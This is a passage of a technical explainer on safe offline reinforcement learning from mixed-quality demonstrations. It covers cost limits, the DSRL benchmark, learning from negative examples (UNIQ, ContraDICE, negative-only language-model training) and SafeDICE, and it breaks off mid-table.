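# Safe reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations: when to avoid recorded behaviour and when to imitate it

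## Two ways in which recorded behaviour can be bad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. The system usually learns by trial and error, trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recordings of earlier behaviour by people or machines. Safe offline reinforcement learning also limits how much harm or rule-breaking the learned behaviour may involve.

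The recordings are rarely all worth copying. Some show dangerous behaviour, such as a driver going through a red light. Others show behaviour that endangers nobody but achieves very little, such as a driver crawling along an empty road. A system that learns to avoid danger by imitating cautious drivers can easily end up driving too slowly to be useful.

The case for learning from recordings is strongest where errors hurt people. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of autonomous driving, where nobody can let a system explore unknown actions on real roads. A car that learned by trial and error would have to collide with things to learn to avoid them. Learning from past driving puts nobody at further risk during training, but the system cannot check its guesses. If no recorded driver ever overtook on a certain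 bend, the data doesn't show what would happen if the system tried it.

### Reward, cost and the limit

A recording is a trajectory, a sequence of states (situations) and the actions taken in them, from start to end. A demonstration is a trajectory that a system learns from. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For instance, at an amber light, a policy might give braking a probability of 0.8 and driving on a probability of 0.2.

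Each step $t$ of a trajectory $\tau$ carries two numbers. The reward $r_t$ measures progress on the task, and the cost $c_t$, which is never negative, measures safety violation. Their totals are the return and the cost of the trajectory:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t r_t, \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t .$$

The cost limit $\kappa$ is the largest total cost that the designer allows. A demonstration is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the limit, whatever its return.

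This example uses four imaginary trips on one route. The designer rewards covering the route quickly, assigns a cost of 6 to running a red light, and sets the cost limit at 1.

| Trip | Return | Cost | Label at a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and safe | 90 | 0 | Safe |
| Quick, through a red light | 100 | 6 | Unsafe |
| Slow and safe | 35 | 0 | Safe |
| Parked throughout | 0 | 0 | Safe |

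A policy does not produce the same trip every time, because its own choices and the traffic both vary. The designer therefore works with expected values, meaning averages over the trips that a policy would produce. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, and Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, both state the problem in three parts, which come to this:

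$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

In words: find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, among those whose expected cost is within the limit and which stay close to $\pi_\beta$, the behaviour that produced the data. $D$ measures the distance between the two, and $\epsilon$ is the most distance allowed. (Many papers also discount later steps, counting them for slightly less than earlier ones.)

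The limit applies to a policy's average cost, so a policy can meet it and still produce an occasional very bad trip. For example, a policy that costs 0 on nine trips out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an expected cost of 1, which meets a limit of 1. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) defines a trajectory as unsafe when its own cost exceeds the limit, and a policy as safe when its expected cost is within the limit. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit at zero, which rules out the occasional bad trip because costs cannot be negative.

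### Copying the data and staying near it

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions likely in the states where they occurred, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs of state $s$ and action $a$. If eight out of ten recorded drivers braked at an amber light, a well-trained policy brakes there with probability 0.8. The objective includes neither reward nor cost, so the policy imitates the driver who ran the red light as closely as any other driver.

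Cloning has another weakness, which *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) describes as compounding error. For example, a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb and reaches a position that no recorded driver was in. It has no example to follow there, so it errs again, and the errors add up over a long trip.

More elaborate methods need some way to compare behaviour over whole trips. One tool is the visitation distribution, which gives how often a policy reaches each pair of state and action. For the parked car, all of the weight sits on one pair: at the kerb, stay put. The usual formula is

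$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The support of a distribution is the set of pairs that occur in it, however rarely. If the slow driver reached normal speed for two seconds on an open stretch, driving at normal speed there makes up a tiny share of the visitation distribution, but it is in the support, just as crawling is.

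KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Let $q$ be the clone that brakes at amber with probability 0.8. A policy that brakes with probability 0.95 has a divergence of about 0.09 from $q$, and one that brakes half the time has a divergence of about 0.22. A policy that sometimes reverses away from the light, which the clone never does, has an infinite divergence.

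Because the learner cannot run trials, it can only guess at the value of actions that are missing from the recordings. Keswani and colleagues include the third part of the problem, the demand to stay near the data, to limit the errors in these guesses. But Yao, Cen and colleagues point out in *OASIS* that a policy held close to aggressive demonstrations breaks the safety limit, while one held close to timid demonstrations loses reward.

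### Four combinations, and why one score is not enough

Return can be high or low, and cost can be within the limit or over it, which gives four combinations.

| | Within the cost limit | Over the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| **High return** | The quick and safe trip | The trip through the red light |
| **Low return** | The slow trip; the parked car | A driver who scrapes several parked cars and gives up halfway |

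Demonstrations that are unsafe and earn low return pose little difficulty, since no designer would want to imitate them. Designers want safe, high-return demonstrations, but these can be hard to collect. Seo and colleagues argue that demonstrations that are both safe and effective are difficult to get from a single expert, and that driving records typically mix fast, risky manoeuvres with cautious ones. Much of the useful data is therefore either safe but low-return or high-return but unsafe.

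Yao and colleagues name the policies behind these two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing them with the best policy that respects the cost limit. A "tempting" policy has a higher return than that policy, and a "conservative" policy has both a lower return and a lower cost. A tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within the limit can have a higher return than the best one. In the example, the red-light trip scores 100 and the best safe trip scores 90, and the extra 10 points come from breaking the rule.

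This is why a single quality score misleads. Of the four trips, the red-light trip has the highest return. One fix is to subtract a penalty, so that each trip scores its return minus some weight times its cost. With a weight of 5, the red-light trip scores 70, still twice the slow trip's 35. With a weight of 17, it scores −2, just below the parked car's 0. That order looks acceptable, but a learner given only the scores −2 and 0 can barely distinguish a car that ran a red light from one that never moved. Liu and colleagues argue that conventional methods swing between too much risk and too much caution because reward and cost are hard to merge into one objective.

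Sorting demonstrations into "good" and "bad" hides the difference between unsafe and ineffective behaviour when the bad group contains both. Gong and colleagues' method does this by putting the lowest-reward safe trajectories in with the unsafe ones. On a slow but legal car trip, every action is permitted, and the fault is that the driver did too little. A trip that runs a red light may be almost entirely competent driving, with one action that nobody should repeat.

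### The label depends on the designer

Whether a demonstration counts as unsafe depends on which events the designer assigned a cost. Researchers in this field often use MetaDrive, a driving simulator. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the default reward is for moving forward along the lane, with a small bonus for speed, and the default cost is 1 for hitting a vehicle, a person or an object, or for leaving the road. The code printed beneath that list has branches for vehicles, objects and leaving the road, but none for hitting a person. Neither the list nor the code has an entry for running a red light or standing still.

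Under those defaults, the red-light trip would have a cost of 0 as long as the car hit nothing. With a return of 100, it would then be the best of the four demonstrations. The parked car would still have a cost of 0 even if it had stopped in a live lane with traffic approaching from behind.

Other users of the same simulator count different events as unsafe. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a widely used public benchmark, includes driving tasks built on MetaDrive. The first version of *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of cost in these tasks as collisions, leaving the road and speeding. A fast trip without a collision can therefore be safe under the simulator's defaults but unsafe in the benchmark.

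Writing a good cost function is hard. Seo and colleagues compare it to the notoriously difficult task of designing rewards, because real safety requirements are nuanced and change with context. Haroon and Fleming try to do without a cost function, using only judgements about which of two short clips is safer and yes-or-no labels for whether each of 200 trajectories exceeded the limit. In their experiments, however, the benchmark's own cost function supplied those judgements, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make errors.

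Whether a demonstration counts as safe depends as much on the limit as on the cost function. If the limit rises from 1 to 6, the same recording of the red-light trip becomes a safe demonstration.

### Normalised scores and the DSRL benchmark

Returns and costs come on different scales in different tasks, so researchers usually report normalised versions. For a policy with average return $R_\pi$ and average cost $C_\pi$, Liu and colleagues use

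$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. (When the limit is zero, they add a small constant to the top and bottom of the cost formula to avoid dividing by zero.) A policy counts as safe when its normalised cost is at most 1.

Suppose a clone of the four trips reproduces each a quarter of the time. Its average return is $(90+100+35+0)/4=56.25$ and average cost is $6/4=1.5$. With recorded returns running from 0 to 100 and a cost limit of 1, the normalised reward is 0.56 and the normalised cost is 1.5. The clone is therefore unsafe, although three of the four trips broke no rule. A clone of only those three trips, without the one that ran the red light, has a cost of 0 and a lower normalised reward of 0.42.

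The same pattern appears at scale in DSRL, which Liu and colleagues built to compare safe offline methods. It holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. In the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, robots reach goals among hazards or run under a speed limit. The eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks are similar but have shorter episodes. The nine MetaDrive tasks involve driving and combine easy, medium and hard roads with sparse, medium and dense traffic. On these driving tasks, a policy cloned from all the data averages a normalised reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.06, while one cloned from the safe trajectories alone averages 0.18 and 0.58. Filtering brings the average cost within the limit but removes more than half the reward.

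Liu and colleagues generated these demonstrations by machine. For most tasks they trained many policies under different cost limits, pooled the trajectories and thinned out near-duplicates; for driving they varied the aggressiveness of a standard driver model. They can also make the data worse on purpose. Removing the higher-return trajectories from the low-cost half produces a "tempting" dataset, where high returns appear only alongside high cost. Removing them from the high-cost half instead produces a "low-reward" dataset. Methods trained on the tempting data usually had high reward and high cost on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, while training on the low-reward data tended to lower the cost.

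A good trajectory in DSRL can come from a poor policy. Some Safety-Gymnasium tasks randomise the starting positions, and Liu and colleagues note that a lucky start can leave a clear path to the goal, which yields a high return with zero cost.

Normalised costs from different papers also need careful comparison, because the raw cost is divided by a limit and papers choose different limits. Liu and colleagues average their results over three limits, which are 10, 20 and 40 for the driving tasks. A clone with a raw cost of 15 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at those limits. Its average of 0.875 counts as safe, even though the clone exceeds the strictest limit. Keswani and colleagues use a single, stricter limit for each family of tasks, 5 for driving and 10 for Safety-Gymnasium.

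Haroon and Fleming measured a raw cost of 22.44 for a policy cloned from all the data on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a small car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Dividing this by their cost limit of 25 gives a normalised cost of 0.90, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe. With a limit of 10, the same policy would have a normalised cost of 2.24 and count as unsafe.

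## Why avoiding bad examples does not by itself say what to do

Once a designer has labelled some demonstrations as bad, an obvious next step is to train a policy to avoid them. This training makes the recorded actions unlikely, whereas imitation would make them likely. Avoidance seems natural for safety because people often agree about which recordings are dangerous. For example, they can tell that a driver should have stopped at a red light without first agreeing on what perfect driving looks like.

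A learner that only avoids a driver's mistakes does not learn what the driver should have done instead. In the methods that work, it gets this from other data or from the policy it starts training with.

### What one bad example rules out

Suppose a car is approaching a red light fast. A policy cloned from mixed recordings gives five actions the probabilities in the middle column, and the designer then rules out driving through the light.

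| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brake smoothly | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Brake hard | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Swerve into the next lane | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Stop in the middle of the junction | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The four remaining probabilities add up to 0.6, so dividing each by 0.6 makes them add up to 1 again. Smooth braking gains the most, but swerving and stopping in the junction also become more likely, even though nobody has judged either to be safe.

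Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive a general form of this rescaling. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as an earlier version of the policy or a clone of the data, and multiply each action's probability by the chance that the action is not bad:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\bigl(1-p_{\text{bad}}(a\mid s)\bigr)}{Z(s)} ,$$

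where $Z(s)$ scales the results to add up to 1. If the designer is only 50% sure that driving through is bad, its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.25 instead of to zero.

The reference policy alone determines how the unlabelled actions are ranked. Suppose swerving was the right choice because a lorry was too close behind for the car to brake. The new policy would still swerve only 8% of the time, and the designer would also have to rule out both kinds of braking to raise that to 50%. Avoidance therefore works about as well as the reference policy would with its known mistakes removed.

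Ruling out an action that had probability $p$ under the reference policy gives the learner $\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$ bits of information. That is 0.74 bits for driving through, 0.07 for swerving, and about 0.001 for an action with a probability of one in a thousand. A bad example therefore provides little information unless the reference policy was likely to make the same mistake. Learning that smooth braking is the right action provides $\log_2\frac{1}{0.3}$, or 1.74 bits.

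In practice, a neural network computes a score for each action, converts the scores into probabilities, and adjusts the scores in small steps rather than rescaling the probabilities all at once. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a step against one action raises the score of every other action in proportion to that action's current probability. This favours the actions that are already likely even more than rescaling does. In the example, one small step would send about 61% of the freed probability to smooth braking, 31% to hard braking and 4% to each of the others, compared with 50%, 33% and 8% each under exact rescaling. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) contains a proof of the same tendency. When a few options hold nearly all the probability,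 most of what one of them loses goes to the others in that group.

### Why training can push a probability down without end

The simplest way to avoid bad actions is to reverse the sign of the cloning loss, $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$, and minimise $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over the bad recordings. This makes training unstable because the reversed loss falls without limit as the probability of a bad action approaches zero. The cloning loss can't fall below zero, which it reaches at a probability of 1.

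Cutting the probability of driving through from 0.4 to 0.04 lowers the reversed loss by 2.3. Cutting it from 0.0004 to 0.00004 lowers the loss by another 2.3, though it makes almost no difference to how the car behaves. Training therefore has no natural stopping point. Since the same network parameters control behaviour in many states, the continued updates can damage actions that were already fine.

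This is easier to see with continuous actions. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle from a bell curve, and the bad recordings show a car drifting slightly left. The policy can make that angle less likely by moving the centre of the curve to the right, and each further move to the right lowers the loss again. Training the policy to avoid a slight drift to the left can therefore teach it to turn the wheel as far right as it will go.

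In *UNIQ*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) tried training a policy only by lowering the log-probability of undesirable demonstrations. The policy performed inconsistently and failed to learn correct behaviour.

One remedy is to use a loss with a lower bound. Zhu and colleagues minimise the bad action's probability instead of its logarithm, and a probability can't go below zero. Both losses push the scores in the same direction, but with different force. For a bad action with probability $p$, the logarithmic loss pushes its score down with a force of $1-p$, and the plain loss with a force of $p(1-p)$. At a probability of 0.4, these forces are 0.6 and 0.24. At 0.001, the logarithmic loss pushes harder, with a force of 0.999, while the plain loss has nearly stopped pushing, with a force of about 0.001.

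A loss can have a lowest value and still make training unstable. Unlikelihood training, a common way to suppress unwanted output in language models, minimises $-\log(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=0$ but grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the harm this does when a flawed answer contains tokens (words or pieces of words) that any answer would contain, such as punctuation. The model is almost certain of those tokens, so the loss becomes very large and training damages basic language skills. The plain loss avoids this problem too, because its force is also close to zero when $p$ is close to 1.

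The other remedy is to keep the policy near a reference policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{bad}}\bigl[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) ,$$

where the first term favours making bad actions unlikely and the second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy.

At the red light, the reference probability of driving through is 0.4. Each tenfold cut in that probability improves the first term by 2.3 and raises the penalty by $0.4\beta\times 2.3$, so the two cancel when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 2.5. At that weight, the best policy is the one in the table's last column, which never drives through and keeps the other actions in their original proportions. With a weight of 5, the best policy still drives through 25% of the time. With a weight below 2.5, there is no best policy, because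 every further cut is an improvement, and training diverges as it does with no penalty.

The right weight is 1 divided by the reference policy's total probability of acting badly, which is $1/0.4=2.5$ here. This weight differs from state to state, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a single number that they tune.

### Learning from rejected actions alone

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this objective using only rejected actions. In one set of experiments, simulated bodies had to stand, walk, run or handle objects. In each state, the reference policy proposed four actions, a learned value function ranked them, and the two worst were rejected. The policy learned these tasks well from the rejected actions alone, as long as the weight $\beta$ was above about 1. Without the KL penalty, the policy could collapse quickly. Policies trained on accepted actions learned equally well at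 any weight, including zero.

These policies had an advantage over a learner with fixed recordings because the researchers regularly replaced the reference policy with the improved one, which then generated new actions for the value function to evaluate. Repeatedly rejecting the worst half of the actions amounts to a search for good ones, which a single round of rejection can't achieve.

Their offline experiment is closer to learning from demonstrations. A robot had to stack objects, and the data were 140,000 recorded episodes of mixed quality. The researchers trained a value function on all of them and used it to mark each action in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. They then compared policies trained on different combinations of accepted and rejected actions.

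| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Clone of all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions, plus the clone of everything | 26 |
| Rejected actions, plus the clone of everything | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Using the rejected actions more than tripled the reward, while using the accepted ones added almost nothing until all three signals were combined. There were too few accepted actions to learn the task from, but the full recordings already contained a lot of good stacking, which only showed once the rejections had cancelled out the bad behaviour. So this success with negative examples relied on 140,000 episodes of other behaviour.

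Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and more natural data might show less of it. The labels were also unusually informative. Each label applied to a single action in a single state and came from a value function trained with rewards. A designer who knows only that a whole trip exceeded its cost limit has much less information.

### UNIQ: moving away from unsafe behaviour

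UNIQ, the method of Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, uses that coarser kind of label. It learns from a small set of undesirable demonstrations, which are unsafe ones in the experiments, and a much larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. No demonstration is labelled as good.

The method looks for a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $r$ together:

$$\min_{\pi}\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r) .$$

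The reward function should give low values to the undesirable behaviour and high values to the learner's own. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how varied the policy's actions are, and $\psi$ is a penalty that restrains the rewards. Hoang and colleagues prove that solving this problem maximises a statistical distance between the visitation distributions of the learned policy and the undesirable policy.

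A handful of bad trajectories covers very few situations, so the algorithm brings in the unlabelled data in three steps:

1. It trains classifiers to estimate how much more often each state-action pair occurs in the undesirable data than in the unlabelled data. A pair that makes up 2% of the first and 0.5% of the second has a ratio of 4.
2. It uses these ratios as weights, so that the large unlabelled set can stand in for the small undesirable one. From this it learns a value for each action, called a Q-value.
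3. It clones the unlabelled data, giving more weight to actions with higher values. An action whose value is 2 points below the average for its state counts for about a seventh as much as an average one.

The policy learns what to do in the third step. UNIQ's objective is to avoid bad demonstrations, but the policy it produces selectively imitates the unlabelled recordings. It can't imitate a safe way to finish a task if those recordings don't contain one.

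The experiments used four Safety-Gym tasks, in which a simulated point or car must reach goals or press buttons without hitting hazards. The table gives the results when the unlabelled data held 1,600 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. Each cell shows return, then cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Clone of all unlabelled data | UNIQ | Trained on safe demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 25 | 26.8 / 42.7 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
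| Car, goals | 25 | 32.0 / 43.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Point, buttons | 25 | 25.9 / 92.9 | 8.8 / 12.2 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car, buttons | 50 | 14.1 / 132.3 | 2.3 / 35.9 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

On all four tasks, UNIQ brought the cost within the limit, but both its cost and its return were lower than those of a policy trained on the safe demonstrations alone. On the button tasks, its return was only about half as high. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesired actions there left "no high-return options to pursue". The unsafe policies had about twice the return of the safe ones with the point agent and six times the return with the car, so moving away from unsafe behaviour also meant moving away from pressing buttons.

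The loss was much smaller where safe behaviour received nearly as much reward as unsafe behaviour. In a task where a simulated cheetah must run within a speed limit, the safe policy used to generate the data received a reward of 2,751 and the unsafe one 3,027. UNIQ, using a single undesirable trajectory, received 2,755 with a safety cost of zero.

The quality of the unlabelled data affected the outcome in Hoang and colleagues' experiments, although they argue that in theory it should not, because the ratios correct for it. When they kept the 1,600 unsafe trajectories and reduced the safe ones from 1,600 to 400 and then to 100, UNIQ's cost on the car's goal task rose from 15.4 to 31.0 and then 53.1. With 100 safe trajectories, UNIQ exceeded the limit on all four tasks. It still had the lowest cost of the six methods compared, which included SafeDICE, an earlier method that gives bad demonstrations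 negative weight and imitates the resulting mixture. Even the best avoidance method in this comparison therefore needed a reasonable share of safe behaviour in the unlabelled data.

### ContraDICE: adding a good example

An obvious response is to show the learner some good behaviour as well. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, do this with a method called ContraDICE. It looks for a visitation distribution $d$ that is close to that of the good demonstrations and far from that of the bad ones:

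$$\min_d\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,\text{good})-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,\text{bad}) .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much avoiding the bad data matters compared with matching the good data. Subtracting a distance might seem to bring back the runaway problem. Writing out the two divergences shows when it doesn't:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum d\log d\;-\;\sum d\log(\text{good})\;+\;\alpha\sum d\log(\text{bad}) .$$

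The last two sums are linear in $d$. The first is convex (bowl-shaped) when $\alpha$ is at most 1, so any minimum that training finds is the best one available. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the first sum is concave, and the lowest points lie at the extremes of $d$.

A case with a single state shows how the objective treats each action. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivative of the objective has to be the same for every action:

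$$(1-\alpha)\log d-\log(\text{good})+\alpha\log(\text{bad})=\text{constant} .$$

Solving for $d$ gives

$$d\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

In a hypothetical example, a car behind a slow lorry can follow, overtake or brake. Good drivers choose these with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and bad drivers with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the formula squares each good-driver probability and divides it by the bad-driver probability, which gives 2.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives learned probabilities of about 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04.

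Good drivers overtook 40% of the time, but the learned policy does so only 7% of the time, because overtaking was even more common among the bad drivers. At $\alpha=0.2$ it would overtake 28% of the time, and at $\alpha=0.8$ less than 0.01% of the time. The objective treats safe and reckless overtakes as the same action if they carry the same label in the same state. If the state recorded whether the oncoming lane was clear, the reckless overtakes would mostly fall into a different state and the safe ones would keep their probability.

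An action that never occurs in the bad data causes the opposite problem. The distance from the bad data becomes infinite if the policy ever takes that action, so the formula gives no usable answer. In practice, the algorithm estimates the ratios with classifiers, which produce finite numbers.

ContraDICE also relies on unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues show that the objective equals

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,\text{union})-\mathbb{E}_{d}[\Psi] ,$$

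where "union" is the good and unlabelled data together. $\Psi$ is a score that is high for pairs more typical of the good data than of the union, and low for pairs more typical of the bad data. The first term ties the policy to the recordings, much as the KL penalty does in the objective of Abdolmaleki and colleagues. Raising $\alpha$ therefore pushes the policy harder away from bad behaviour and also loosens its tie to the data. At $\alpha=1$ the tie disappears. Hoang and colleagues used values between 0.2 and 0.8, and a modified version of the method that allowed values of 1 or more performed poorly.

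The experiments used 18 simulated robotics datasets: eight for walking and running, eight for a robot hand and two for kitchen tasks. The good data in each was a single expert trajectory. The bad data was ten trajectories in the walking and running datasets and 25 in the others. The unlabelled data combined a large set of poor or mediocre recordings with one to 100 expert trajectories. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

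| Method | Labelled data used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the expert trajectory | Good | 2.9 |
| Clone of the unlabelled data | None | 26.4 |
| ContraDICE without bad data | Good | 78.8 |
| Naive method with two classifiers | Good and bad | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

Adding the bad data raised ContraDICE's average by 15 points. On one dataset for a task where a robot hand moves a ball, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. In further tests, ten bad trajectories helped about as much as two to four extra expert trajectories.

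Bad examples can do more harm than good in a method that handles them carelessly. The naive method had the same three kinds of data and scored far less than ContraDICE did without any bad examples. Hoang and colleagues built it by extending an earlier algorithm with one classifier for good behaviour and one for bad, and subtracting the bad classifier's output from the good one's. Part of its loss divides by that difference, which approaches zero wherever behaviour looks equally good and bad. That may be one reason it failed.

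The paper's introduction gives unsafe lane changes and harmful medical treatments as examples of what a learner should avoid, but the experiments contain neither. Their bad data is mostly unskilled behaviour, taken from robots moving at random, half-trained policies, or human recordings of hand movements and imitations of them. None of these tasks measures safety cost. The 15 points therefore come from distinguishing clumsy from competent behaviour. If the bad data were unsafe trips, the formula would also penalise any competent driving that was more common in them than in good trips.

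### Language models trained only on wrong answers

The strongest results for purely negative training come from language models. Zhu and colleagues gave two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, 7,500 math problems and sampled eight answers to each. A program checked the answers, and the models trained only on the wrong ones.

The table gives the first model's results on test problems from the same collection. The last column is the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of 256 attempts.

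| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with the standard PPO algorithm | 76.6% | 96.3% |

With a single attempt, the model trained on mistakes alone came within a point of standard training. It also kept the variety in its answers, which the model trained on correct answers partly lost.

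This was possible because, before any training, the model could already solve 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its distribution already contained right answers mixed with wrong ones, so suppressing the wrong ones was enough to make the right ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative training refines a model's existing knowledge and does not introduce new behaviour.

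The researchers used no KL penalty and got better results without one. The bounded loss limited how strongly training could push the model, and clipping limited the size of each update. The models also produced new answers throughout training, so when they stopped making a mistake there was nothing left to penalise. Performance still declined after hundreds of steps, but not when the researchers added correct answers at a tenth of the weight. They note that they tested only Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning.

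This kind of training has another advantage over training on recordings because the learner gets feedback on its new actions. In the red-light example, ruling out driving through made swerving more likely. A learner that keeps acting will sometimes swerve, receive a penalty and correct itself. It could not learn that swerving is also wrong from recordings of drivers running red lights alone.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemma 2B, on rejected answers alone. They used the logarithmic loss, which in their case needed a sufficiently strong KL penalty. Their model improved too, but it learned faster from accepted and rejected answers together.

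*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) draws the much broader conclusion from results like these that telling a model what to avoid is inherently better than telling it what to prefer. It argues that people can list errors, while good answers vary endlessly with context. That argument fits a rule such as "do not drive through a red light", but not the mathematics experiments, where each problem has essentially one right answer and any number of wrong ones. The paper attributes the success of negative training to pre-training, which has already given the model a distribution over plausible answers. On that account, the success depends on the model having first been trained to imitate an enormous amount of text.

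The kind of wrong answer also matters. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports on models trained to answer medical exam questions using pairs of a right option and a randomly chosen wrong one. Two models with strong prior knowledge scored 8 and 14 points lower than they did after imitating only the right answers. A third, with the weakest prior knowledge, scored 7 points higher. The paper attributes this to random wrong answers containing little information for a model already unlikely to choose them, as the calculation in bits would predict. Because the pairs included right answers, this is only indirect evidence about avoidance alone. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors, and presents a method for generating wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

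Some experiments described as learning from mistakes do not test avoidance, because the model also learns what to do instead. In *ReNIO* (2026), models trained only on their own incorrect answers did better at mathematics than models trained only on their correct ones, but a teacher model guided them through the incorrect answers.

*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) goes further and fine-tunes a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model improved substantially on a hard mathematics exam, though it stayed 5–10% behind one trained on the same number of correct solutions. Much of the reasoning in the wrong solutions was sound, including the parts where the writer checked a step or tried another approach, but a label based only on the final answer doesn't show this.

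## Removing the danger from a successful demonstration

Like those wrong solutions, an unsafe demonstration is often mostly sound. If the recording of the red-light trip has 600 steps and the car spent five of them crossing against the light, the other 595 show driving that a learner could copy. Rejecting the whole trip makes all 600 steps less likely.

Researchers often create successful but dangerous demonstrations on purpose. For *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained one policy with a penalty for cost and another without it, then recorded both. On a task where a simulated body must walk without moving its joints too fast, both policies earned an average return of 940, but the average cost was 56 with the penalty and 378 without it.

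According to *CARF* (2026), most imitation learning treats failed runs as unusable or harmful. Some methods go further and train the policy to avoid the entire run. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), a robot's sequence of actions scores 1 if the task succeeds and −1 if it fails, so every action in a failed sequence gets the same negative score.

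A designer who has a cost for every step can look up which steps were dangerous. When only whole trajectories are labelled, the learner has to infer the dangerous steps, usually by comparing a few unsafe demonstrations with a large unlabelled set and looking for what is more common in the unsafe ones.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the unsafe share

SafeDICE treats the unlabelled data as a mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of it comes from unsafe behaviour, its visitation distribution is

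$$d_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{safe}}+\alpha\,d_{\text{unsafe}} ,$$

and rearranging gives the safe part:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_{\text{mix}}-\alpha\,d_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\alpha} .$$

The labelled unsafe demonstrations supply $d_{\text{unsafe}}$. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical state-action pairs when 30% of the mixture is unsafe.

| Pair | Frequency in the mixture | Frequency in unsafe data | Estimated safe frequency |
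|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk driving on an open road | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
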